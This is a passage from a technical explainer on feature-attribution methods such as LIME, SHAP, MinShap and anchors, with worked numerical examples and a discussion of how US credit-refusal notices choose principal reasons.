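LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler one. It creates many altered copies of the input, with a random set of features removed from each, and runs the model on all of them. It gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original, then fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients b₁ to b_d are the scores. They minimise

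Σ π(S) · (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − v(S))² + Ω(b)

where the inner sum covers the features in S, π(S) is the weight of the copy that keeps those features, and Ω is a penalty that favours simple explanations. The penalty often pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the list.

For the three-feature model with a zero baseline, there are only eight possible copies. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight and the penalty is left out, the fitted scores are 2, 0.67 and 0.67. If the weights fall off much more steeply, so that almost only the original and its nearest neighbours count, the scores for x₂ and x₃ approach 1, the value they get under single removal. With equal weights, both scores are 0.5. How local the explanation is therefore depends on how steeply the weights fall off, and the model provides no basis for choosing that setting.

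Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, prove that this holds in general. Without the penalty, one choice of weights turns LIME's fit into single removal, another into adding single features, and another into the Shapley value. KernelSHAP relies on the last of these, using the weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when S contains every feature or none, so the fitted model has to match v exactly in those two cases. This is how KernelSHAP secures completeness, which an ordinary LIME explanation need not have.

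### Three choices behind the scores

Covert and colleagues show more broadly that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, all remove features and measure the effect. Each method combines three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects of removing many sets of features. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Method | Replacement for removed features | Behaviour measured | Summary |
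|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One output | Remove one feature at a time |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey pixels | One output | Weighted linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | Values from the data, ignoring the kept features | One output | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values from the data, ignoring the kept features | Error in predicting the target | Remove one feature at a time |
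| SAGE | Values likely given the kept features | Error in predicting the target | Shapley value |
| Shapley Effects | Values likely given the kept features | Difference from the model's full output | Shapley value |

A researcher can change any one of these choices and keep the others. Covert and colleagues combined them to build more than 60 new methods. Plain gradients fall outside the framework because they change a feature slightly instead of removing it. Some methods within the framework don't fully remove features. For example, blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable.

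A score can measure a feature's effect on the model's output or on its accuracy in predicting the target, depending on which behaviour is being explained. Suppose the target in the example is Y = 2x₁ + x₂, so the model should not depend on x₃. Removing x₃ by averaging over its two values turns the model into 2x₁ + 0.5x₂. The mean squared error in predicting Y falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so x₃ scores −0.125 for predicting the target. The mean squared difference from the full model's output rises from 0 to 0.125, so x₃ scores +0.125 for its effect on the output. A feature can thus influence a model while making its predictions worse. Explaining a bad prediction requires the score based on the output, while deciding which data to collect requires the one based on the target.

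The framework also relates removal to statistical association. Covert and colleagues consider classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities. If removed features take values that are likely given the kept ones, and the model has learned the true probabilities, then the predictive value of a set of features equals its mutual information with the target, plus a constant. Adding one feature to an empty set therefore raises the predictive value by that feature's mutual information with the target. Few real models have learned the true probabilities, so the match is approximate in practice. Measuring the loss against the model's output instead of the target gives a corresponding result that doesn't require an ideal model.

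### Marginal and conditional removal

Most models cannot run with a value missing, so a method that removes a feature has to put something in its place. A fixed baseline is one solution. The two main alternatives draw the replacement values from the data. Let x_S be the values of the kept features and X_R the removed ones. Marginal removal draws the removed features without regard to the kept ones:

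v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional removal averages over cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two are the same when features are independent, as they have been so far. They can differ sharply when features are correlated. Keep x₁ at 1 but change the data so that x₃ is always a copy of x₂. Then compare f with a second model that ignores x₃:

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂

In every record x₂ and x₃ are both 0 or both 1, so f and g give the same output for every record. These are the scores of x₂ and x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with x₁ scoring zero throughout:

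| Model and score | Marginal: x₂ | Marginal: x₃ | Conditional: x₂ | Conditional: x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, single removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| f, Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| g, single removal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g, Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional single removal gives every feature a score of zero, because the removed feature's value can be inferred from the remaining copy. The conditional Shapley value splits the credit between the copies, so x₃ gets half even for g, which never uses x₃. Marginal removal scores g correctly, but it requires running both models on inputs such as (1, 1, 0), which never occur in the data.

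Researchers disagree about which fault is worse. According to Sarpong and Commey, Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum recommend marginal removal for almost every purpose because they say conditional removal confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland took the opposite view for work on financial risk, arguing that marginal removal tests a model on combinations of feature values that never arise and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. A model may behave almost arbitrarily on such inputs because training did not constrain its behaviour there.

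Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with an argument from probability. If f(x) estimates Y given all the features, then the estimate given only some of them must be the average of f over the cases that share those values. Any other estimate breaks the laws of probability for that data. In the example, every record with x₂ = 1 has an output of 3, so 3 is the only coherent estimate given only x₂. Marginal removal gives 2.5 for f, which is not the average output of any group of records with x₂ = 1. A zero baseline is coherent only for data in which every removed feature is always zero.

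This argument is sound, but it concerns what one can infer from a feature, and many people who ask for an explanation want to know what the model does with it. Covert and colleagues accept that marginal removal may suit these people better. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting x₃ from g would change its outputs should use marginal removal, which correctly gives x₃ a score of zero. An auditor may want to know whether a model's outputs reveal applicants' ethnicity through other features, even if the model ignores the ethnicity field. Conditional removal gives her that information by crediting the unused field.

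Conditional removal is also harder to carry out. It requires the distribution of the removed features for every set of kept ones, and a dataset with many features may contain no records that match a given combination. Researchers approximate these distributions with a simple statistical model of the data, or with a generative model that fills in plausible values. KernelSHAP uses marginal removal by default, while TreeSHAP offers marginal removal and an approximate form of conditional removal, so the statement "We used SHAP" doesn't specify how the features were removed. The two approaches can give the same Shapley values even when features are dependent, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the values always differ in that case. In the table's row for f, the model treats x₂ and x₃ alike, so symmetry splits the same total evenly between them under both approaches.

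### Different questions, different rankings

Returning to the original data, in which x₂ and x₃ are independent, these are the scores for f at (1, 1, 1):

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | None | 0.58 | 0.58 | Does the output vary in line with this feature across the data? |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | How much does this feature reveal about the output? |
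| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Single removal, zero baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | How much would the output fall if this feature alone were zero? |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | What is this feature's weight in a linear model fitted nearby? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | What is this feature's share of the rise along a straight line from zero? |
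| Shapley value, zero baseline | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does this feature add on average as features join in random order? |
| Shapley value, data as baseline | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | What is this feature's share of the difference from the average record? |

Five of these scores put x₁ first and three put it last, although the model and the input are the same in every row. x₁ accounts for most of the output when the baseline is zero, but for nothing when the baseline is the data, because every record has the same x₁ and so it cannot explain why this output is above average. People leave oxygen out of everyday explanations of fire for the same reason. "Most strongly associated" therefore covers several measures that answer different questions, and a ranking means little unless the reader knows which question it answers.

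Sarpong and Commey describe the differences between such methods in terms of five choices:

- the value function, which says what the output is when some features are absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs, as in LIME
- the conservation rule

The conservation rule applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and the rule keeps the total constant. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes attribution scores to report these choices, along with the exact output being explained and what counted as a feature.

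These choices also matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between methods that make different choices can depend partly on the model, although Sarpong and Commey conclude that it reflects only those choices. For example, multiplying each gradient by its feature's value gives x₂ a score of 1, while integrated gradients from zero gives it 0.5. The two methods would agree exactly for a linear model with no constant term, so the gap is evidence that x₂ does not act on the output in a simple linear way.

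## Cutting a ranking down to a short list

A scoring method ranks every feature, but an explanation usually shows only the first few. Choosing the cutoff is a separate step, and it can mislead the reader even when every score is correct, because some features repeat one another and others matter only in combination.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule keeps the k highest-scoring features, for some fixed k. A threshold keeps every feature that scores above a set value. A share rule adds features from the top until they account for, say, 80 per cent of the total score.

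The choice of rule can change the list considerably, as scores from Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, show. These researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, simulated credit-card data and trained a neural network to estimate each applicant's probability of default. They took two applicants whom the model would refuse and compared each with an approved applicant. A form of the Shapley value then divided the gap in each comparison among ten features. The three rules would cut their rankings as follows:

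| Rule | Applicant with 29% estimated risk | Applicant with 86% estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | Credit age, recent credit inquiries | Accounts 30 days past due, amount past due |
| At least 10% of the total each | Credit age, recent credit inquiries | Accounts 30 days past due, amount past due, credit age, accounts 60 days past due |
| Enough to reach 80% of the total | Credit age, recent credit inquiries | Accounts 30 days past due, amount past due, credit age |

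The rules agree about the less risky applicant because two features make up 91 per cent of the gap. For the other applicant, the four leading shares are 31, 29, 27 and 17 per cent, so the list has no obvious cutoff. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a few other features lowered the estimated risk. Anyone who uses a share rule must therefore decide how to treat negative scores.

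People usually choose the cut-off by judgement. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, note that thresholds on average SHAP values generally have no formal statistical guarantee. One precaution is to try several cut-offs. In tests of text classifiers, Jay DeYoung and colleagues kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results (described in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

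A sparsity penalty makes the cut while a simpler model is being fitted, as in LIME. The best-known version is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients b that minimise

½ E[(f(x) − Σ bᵢxᵢ)²] + λ Σ |bᵢ|

Suppose the output and the features all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the features are independent. Each coefficient then equals the feature's correlation with the output, moved towards zero by λ, and it becomes exactly zero if the correlation is smaller than λ in absolute value. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, both features stay on the list when λ is 0.1, but only the first does when λ is 0.7. The user has to choose λ instead of k.

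L2X, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to select k features for each input. A second network, trained at the same time, learns to predict the model's output from only those features, and the selector learns to choose sets that make this prediction easier. L2X therefore scores whole sets instead of single features. However, the selector's choice can itself encode the output, which makes the selected features look more informative than they are.

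### Why the k highest features may not be the best k

Taking the top k gives the best set of that size if the value of a set is the sum of its members' scores. Redundant features break this condition. Suppose a model's output depends on income and savings, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1:

f = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings

The application form has two entries for income, one yearly and one monthly. After rescaling, they are identical, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the output. Savings has a correlation of 0.6. The square of a correlation is the share of the output's variance that a feature explains by itself, which is 64 per cent for either income entry and 36 per cent for savings. The top two features are therefore the two income entries, which together still explain only 64 per cent of the variance, while one income entry and savings together explain all of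 it.

The opposite problem arises when features are informative only together, like the two coin flips in the model that outputs 1 when they differ (a rule called exclusive-or). Suppose the data also contain a third feature, which the model ignores but which happens to match the output in 60 per cent of records. Ranking features by their individual association with the output puts the third feature first and leaves the two flips tied at zero. A top-two list then contains the third feature and one of the flips, and the best guess from that pair is right only 60 per cent of the time, while a guess from both flips would always be right.

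Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, work through both cases for a lender trying to predict default, which is the target and not the model's output. They measure evidence as the change in the log-odds of default, where the odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. If learning an applicant's credit-card use raises the probability from 10 to 20 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. Let W be the evidence from both features together. Each feature then contributes the following amount:

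| When the lender learns the feature | Two identical copies | Exclusive-or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the other feature | W | 0 |
| After the other feature | 0 | W |
| Average of the two orders | W/2 | W/2 |

The Shapley values in the last row are the same in both cases, but one copy is enough by itself, while one half of an exclusive-or pair is useless without the other. A rule that uses only the Shapley values therefore cannot determine whether to keep one feature or both.

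Splitting credit can also push an important quantity down the list. If the form had five identical income entries and the model gave each a weight of 0.16, the output would be the same as before. With a zero baseline and an applicant whose income and savings both equal 1, each income entry would score 0.16 and savings would score 0.6. Savings would rank first, although income contributes 0.8 in total.

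We could avoid these problems by testing every possible set of k features. Testing all 27,405 ways to choose 4 features from 30 may be manageable, but there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100, so most methods don't test every set.

### Methods that penalise redundancy

One shortcut is to build the list one feature at a time and penalise any candidate that repeats what the list already contains. Hanchuan Peng, Fuhui Long and Chris Ding described a well-known version in 2005, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. If S is the set chosen so far, the next feature is the one with the highest value of

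I(xᵢ; f(x)) − (1/|S|) Σ I(xᵢ; xⱼ)

where I is mutual information and the sum runs over the features j in S. The method was designed for choosing features that predict a target, so Y often takes the place of f(x). To see how it works in the income example, we can use correlations in place of mutual information. Once yearly income is on the list, monthly income scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and savings scores 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so savings comes next.

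The penalty doesn't help with exclusive-or. Each coin flip has zero association with the output and with the other flip, so it scores zero even when the other flip is already on the list. The formula measures association only between pairs of variables, and here the association appears only when all three are considered together.

MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti's method, starts from the same contributions as the Shapley value but takes their minimum instead of their average. A feature stays on the list only if it adds something in every order. They illustrate this with a chain in which x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and x₃ influences the target Y. The variance of x₁ is 1, and each later step adds independent noise with variance 1. The table shows how much each feature reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y:

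| Order of entry | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three features have positive Shapley values, but x₁ and x₂ add nothing to a prediction of Y once x₃ is known. MinShap keeps only x₃. That list is right for predicting Y, but it leaves out x₁, which influences everything after it and so matters to someone who wants to change Y by acting early in the chain.

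MinShap assumes what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to some set, it also adds nothing to any larger set. Exclusive-or violates this, because each flip adds nothing by itself but everything once the other is present. MinShap would score both flips zero and drop them. It would also drop both of two identical features, since each adds nothing once the other is present, even though removing both loses the information they carry.

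In practice, MinShap samples a limited number of orders and keeps a feature if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a statistical threshold. Zheng and Raskutti tested it on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 records, repeating each test 100 times. To measure stability, they divided the number of features that two lists shared by the number that appeared on either list. MinShap averaged between 0.78 and 0.98. A common alternative, which compares prediction error with and without each feature, averaged between 0.67 and 0.74. Running that alternative on many subsamples and keeping only the features it chose in most of them made it about as stable as MinShap but much slower.

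The lasso's results show that a method can return the same wrong list every time. Its accuracy was low on all the non-linear datasets, even though its stability score was a perfect 1.00 on two of them.

### Why the list can change when a model is retrained

So far the model has been fixed, but many different models may fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With two identical income entries, a model can use the yearly figure, the monthly figure or half of each without changing its output for any applicant. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, the models' outputs differ slightly, though their accuracy may be almost the same.

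Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019 that analysts report the range of importance a feature can have across all models whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's. In this example, yearly income can have anywhere from none to all of the importance of income. A single model gives one point in that range, and its accuracy doesn't show how wide the range is.

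Gradient boosting, a popular method for tables of data, can magnify a small initial difference between features. It builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If an early tree uses salary, it removes much of the error that a correlated feature such as bonus could have corrected, so later trees are less likely to use bonus. Which feature is used first can depend on the random sample of data.

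Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no method can fully remove this instability while ranking every feature. Their paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, with no known peer review. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution score in that model.
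- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Suppose that one trained model scores salary higher than bonus, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires bonus to come first. The ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

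This proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues describe it as deliberately simple. Its practical importance depends on how often models trained on the same data actually reverse the order. The theorem also uses a definition of stability so demanding that no ranking that depends on the model could satisfy it. It doesn't show that a feature ranking for one particular model is wrong. If a bank uses a model that relies on salary, "salary" is a correct account of what influenced the model's output, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on bonus.

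To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting. The flip rate is how often two models put a pair of features in opposite orders, so 50 per cent is a coin toss. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 per cent. In a separate study of breast-cancer data, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 per cent.

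The survey's headline figure includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, and datasets with more features have more pairs. This probably explains part of why 93 per cent of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35 per cent of those with fewer. The unstable pair may also be far down the ranking, where it would never affect a short list. On the other hand, 20 models per dataset may be too few to detect some unstable pairs. The preprint gives the chance of detection as 32 per cent in its abstract and about 60 per cent in its account of the survey, so it is unclear how many the survey missed.

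Two features swap places in a ranking only if they are both correlated and similar in importance. In real data from Lending Club, a US loan company, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the models, and the two never came close to swapping places. No other correlated pair in that dataset was unstable.

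Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's SHAP values across them. Features that are truly interchangeable then come out roughly equal, and the explanation can report a tie. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed a more cautious remedy in 2023, which is to rank one feature above another only if all the models with good performance agree. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. For example, suppose two equally accurate models give these scores:

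| Feature | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Bonus | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Months at address | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank salary and bonus above months at address, so the top two features are the same in each. The models differ on which of the two comes first, so a list with one feature would be arbitrary. If salary scored 6 in Model A, averaging would put it first at 4.5, but the partial order would still leave the pair unranked. Averaging gives a more complete ranking, but it can include claims that some good models contradict, which the partial order avoids.

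### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States must cut such rankings down to short lists. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the principal reasons, in a document called an adverse action notice, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

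According to Shanklin and colleagues, the commentary also says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A fixed cut-off therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, because a lender that always reports two factors could omit a third that mattered almost as much. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

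These rules also apply to lenders that use machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the statute and the commentary still apply. A 2026 rule changed parts of Regulation B but not its notice requirements.

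The commentary lets a lender choose as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. These two comparisons can give different reasons, as Ana's refusal shows. Suppose applicants who only just pass at her bank average 10 months at their address, debt at 12 per cent of income and an income of 40 thousand. Their output is exactly 0.50.

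| Input feature | Effect for Ana, compared with all applicants | Effect for Ana, compared with those who just pass |
|---|---|---|
| Months at address | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Debt | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0 |

The model and her application are the same in both comparisons, but her short time at her address is the main reason in the first and a minor one in the second, where debt accounts for nine-tenths of the gap.

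The choice of comparison group can matter even among applicants who barely pass. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Late payments were the leading reason for refusal when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who barely passed. The leading reason became credit use when the comparison was with applicants who barely passed despite more similar payment histories, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

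The procedure that Nair and colleagues designed at Wells Fargo, and for which the bank later filed a patent application, has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that the bank can explain to an applicant.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's in every possible order, and average how much each switch changes the log-odds of default.
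4. Report the factors with the largest averages.

Grouping removes much of the redundancy. Before grouping, the two leading reasons for the applicant with an 86 per cent risk were the number of accounts 30 days past due and the amount past due, which are nearly the same reason. Nair and colleagues merged the three measures of late payment into one factor, which accounted for 76 per cent of the gap. Credit age was second at 30 per cent, so a two-item list would now contain two distinct reasons. Grouping takes judgement, though, because a factor that is too broad gives the applicant little to act on. An applicant whose notice cites "revolving credit" can't tell whether the problem is a high balance or a low credit limit.

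Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the purpose of these notices justifies the choices in the procedure. They found good grounds for using a reference applicant close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, one of the methods in the commentary uses applicants who just pass, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the example that Nair and colleagues published uses an applicant with a default risk of 1.6 per cent, well below the 25 per cent limit for approval.

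This makes a large difference for the less risky of their two refused applicants. Her log-odds of default were about 0.22 above the limit, but 3.24 above the reference applicant's. The published scores therefore divide up a gap more than 14 times as large as the one that caused her refusal. Nair and colleagues do discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference, but they warn that the position of the approval boundary is uncertain because it is estimated from data, and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

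Shanklin and colleagues do not find a clear justification for how the procedure treats interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if this factor alone improves |
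|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the two factors it leaves out would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what each would change alone is an incomplete solution because it would leave out two bad factors if either were enough for the same penalty, as with the two beetle mutations. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves this choice open. The Shapley ranking is appropriate if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, but the commentary doesn't define the term that way. Their example is a strong argument against relying on the Shapley ranking alone, because one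 purpose of the notices is to help people find and correct errors in their records.

Retraining a model can also change the main reason it gives for a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 refused applicants. For 43 per cent of these applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model was used.

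The preprint recommends averaging across models here too, but this fits poorly with the duty to report factors the lender actually scored. If the model that refused an applicant used salary but not bonus, an average over other models could still put bonus in the notice. Grouping the five kinds of income into one factor is a better first step, because a switch between salary and bonus would then not change the stated reason.

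## Sets of features that suffice for an output, and sets that can change it

An applicant cannot learn from a ranked list what would happen to the output if the listed features stayed the same or changed. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a notice could list two leading factors and omit two others that would each have helped the applicant more. Another way to choose a subset is to keep only the features needed to guarantee something about the output.

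### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

A set of features is sufficient if the model returns the same output whenever those features keep their present values, whatever values the others take. For an input v and a set S:

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it leaves a set that no longer guarantees the output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation and use it to answer "Why this output?"

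A contrastive set answers "Why not a different output?" Changing the values of its members, with the rest held fixed, can change the output:

for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller set inside it can change the output.

This example assumes that no applicant earns 140 thousand or more. Ana's 5 months at her address and her debt of 30 per cent then guarantee that she is refused the loan. Neither feature guarantees this alone, so together they form a minimal sufficient set. With her other features unchanged, she would get the loan if she had been at her address for 55 months, or if her debt were 10 per cent. Time at address and debt are therefore each a contrastive set with one member. Income belongs to no minimal set of either kind.

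The minimal sufficient sets and the minimal contrastive sets determine each other. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Huang credit the proof for classifiers to Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues in 2020, and trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

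To prove this, suppose S shares no feature with some contrastive set. We can then hold S fixed and change the output by changing the features in the contrastive set, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change outside S alters the output, so the features outside S include a minimal contrastive set. A set is therefore sufficient if and only if it shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set. Exchanging the two kinds of set gives the other half of the proof.

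### What sets and scores each leave out

One model has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The table compares it with a second model at the input (1, 1, 1), where both output 1. The Shapley values use a baseline of zero.

| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets | Shapley values of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
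| (x₁ or x₂) and x₃ | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

In the first model, x₃ gets credit in four of the six orders, those where it is added before x₁ and x₂ are both present. The feature x₁ gets credit only in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, and x₂ only in the order x₁, x₂, x₃.

Both models have the same scores, but changing x₃ to 0 changes only the second model's output. The scores match because the sufficient sets of one model are the contrastive sets of the other. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that two families of sets related by hitting-set duality always give the same Shapley values.

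The sets show how features combine, but not how much a feature would have to change. Ana's minimal sets are the same at the second bank, whose model penalises only applicants with less than 12 months at the address and debt above 25 per cent. She would need 55 months at the address for the first bank and 12 for the second, but the sets don't show either number.

### Several correct explanations of one output

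An output can have several minimal sufficient sets because a model may be able to reach it in several ways. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old with a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000 applies for an education loan. The approval has three minimal sufficient sets: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

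Each set is a correct explanation of why the lender approved the loan. But an applicant who learns only about age and purpose cannot tell whether her credit score played any part. Showing her every set would fix this in a case this small, but a model with many features can have far too many sets to read.

Biradar and colleagues therefore turn the sets into scores in three ways. The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, so all four features score 1. The Deegan-Packel index splits one point equally among the features in each set, so age and purpose score 1/2 each, and credit score and balance score 1 each. The responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest of these sets that contains the feature. It gives the same scores as the Deegan-Packel index here, but a feature that belonged to two pairs would score 1 on the Deegan-Packel index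 and 1/2 on the responsibility index.

The last index is named after Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, but the two can disagree. The index is higher when a feature needs few others to secure the output, whereas Chockler and Halpern count the other changes needed before the outcome depends on the feature, and give a higher score when fewer are needed. This applicant would lose the loan only if her credit score, her balance and either her age or the loan's purpose changed, so all four features score 1/3 on their measure.

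### Accepting less than a guarantee

A set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take may have to be large. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) computed minimal sufficient sets for a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical measurements. The sets contained about 8 of the 13 on average. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller sets that usually preserve the output.

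Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, are rules of this kind. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets, such as "debt above 25 per cent". Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same output when the conditions hold and the other features vary at random. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a minimum precision.

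Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, treat precision as a probability of sufficiency and add a probability of necessity, which is the share of inputs with this output that meet the conditions. For the model (x₁ and x₂) or x₃, with each feature independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the figures are:

| Condition | Precision (sufficiency) | Coverage | Necessity |
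|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the minimum precision is 0.95, the best anchor is x₃ = 1, because it covers twice as many inputs as the rule with x₁ and x₂. If the minimum is 0.6, the empty rule meets it and covers every input, but explains nothing.

Anchors returns one rule. Watson and colleagues instead list every condition that passes the threshold, unless a preferable condition also passes, and let the user define what is preferable. With a threshold of 0.95 and a preference for fewer conditions within any one rule, their list contains both x₃ = 1 and the pair x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which together cover every case where the output is 1. They measure necessity over a population, so a condition can have high necessity even if changing it would not change the output in a particular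 case. The condition x₃ = 1 has a necessity of 0.8, but changing x₃ alone at (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace the requirement that other features may take any value with a single test. A sufficient input subset is a small set of features that still produces the decision when a mask, usually the average value, replaces all the others. The search works as follows:

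1. Mask features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss weakens the decision least.
2. Restore features in reverse order until the decision returns. These features form the first subset.
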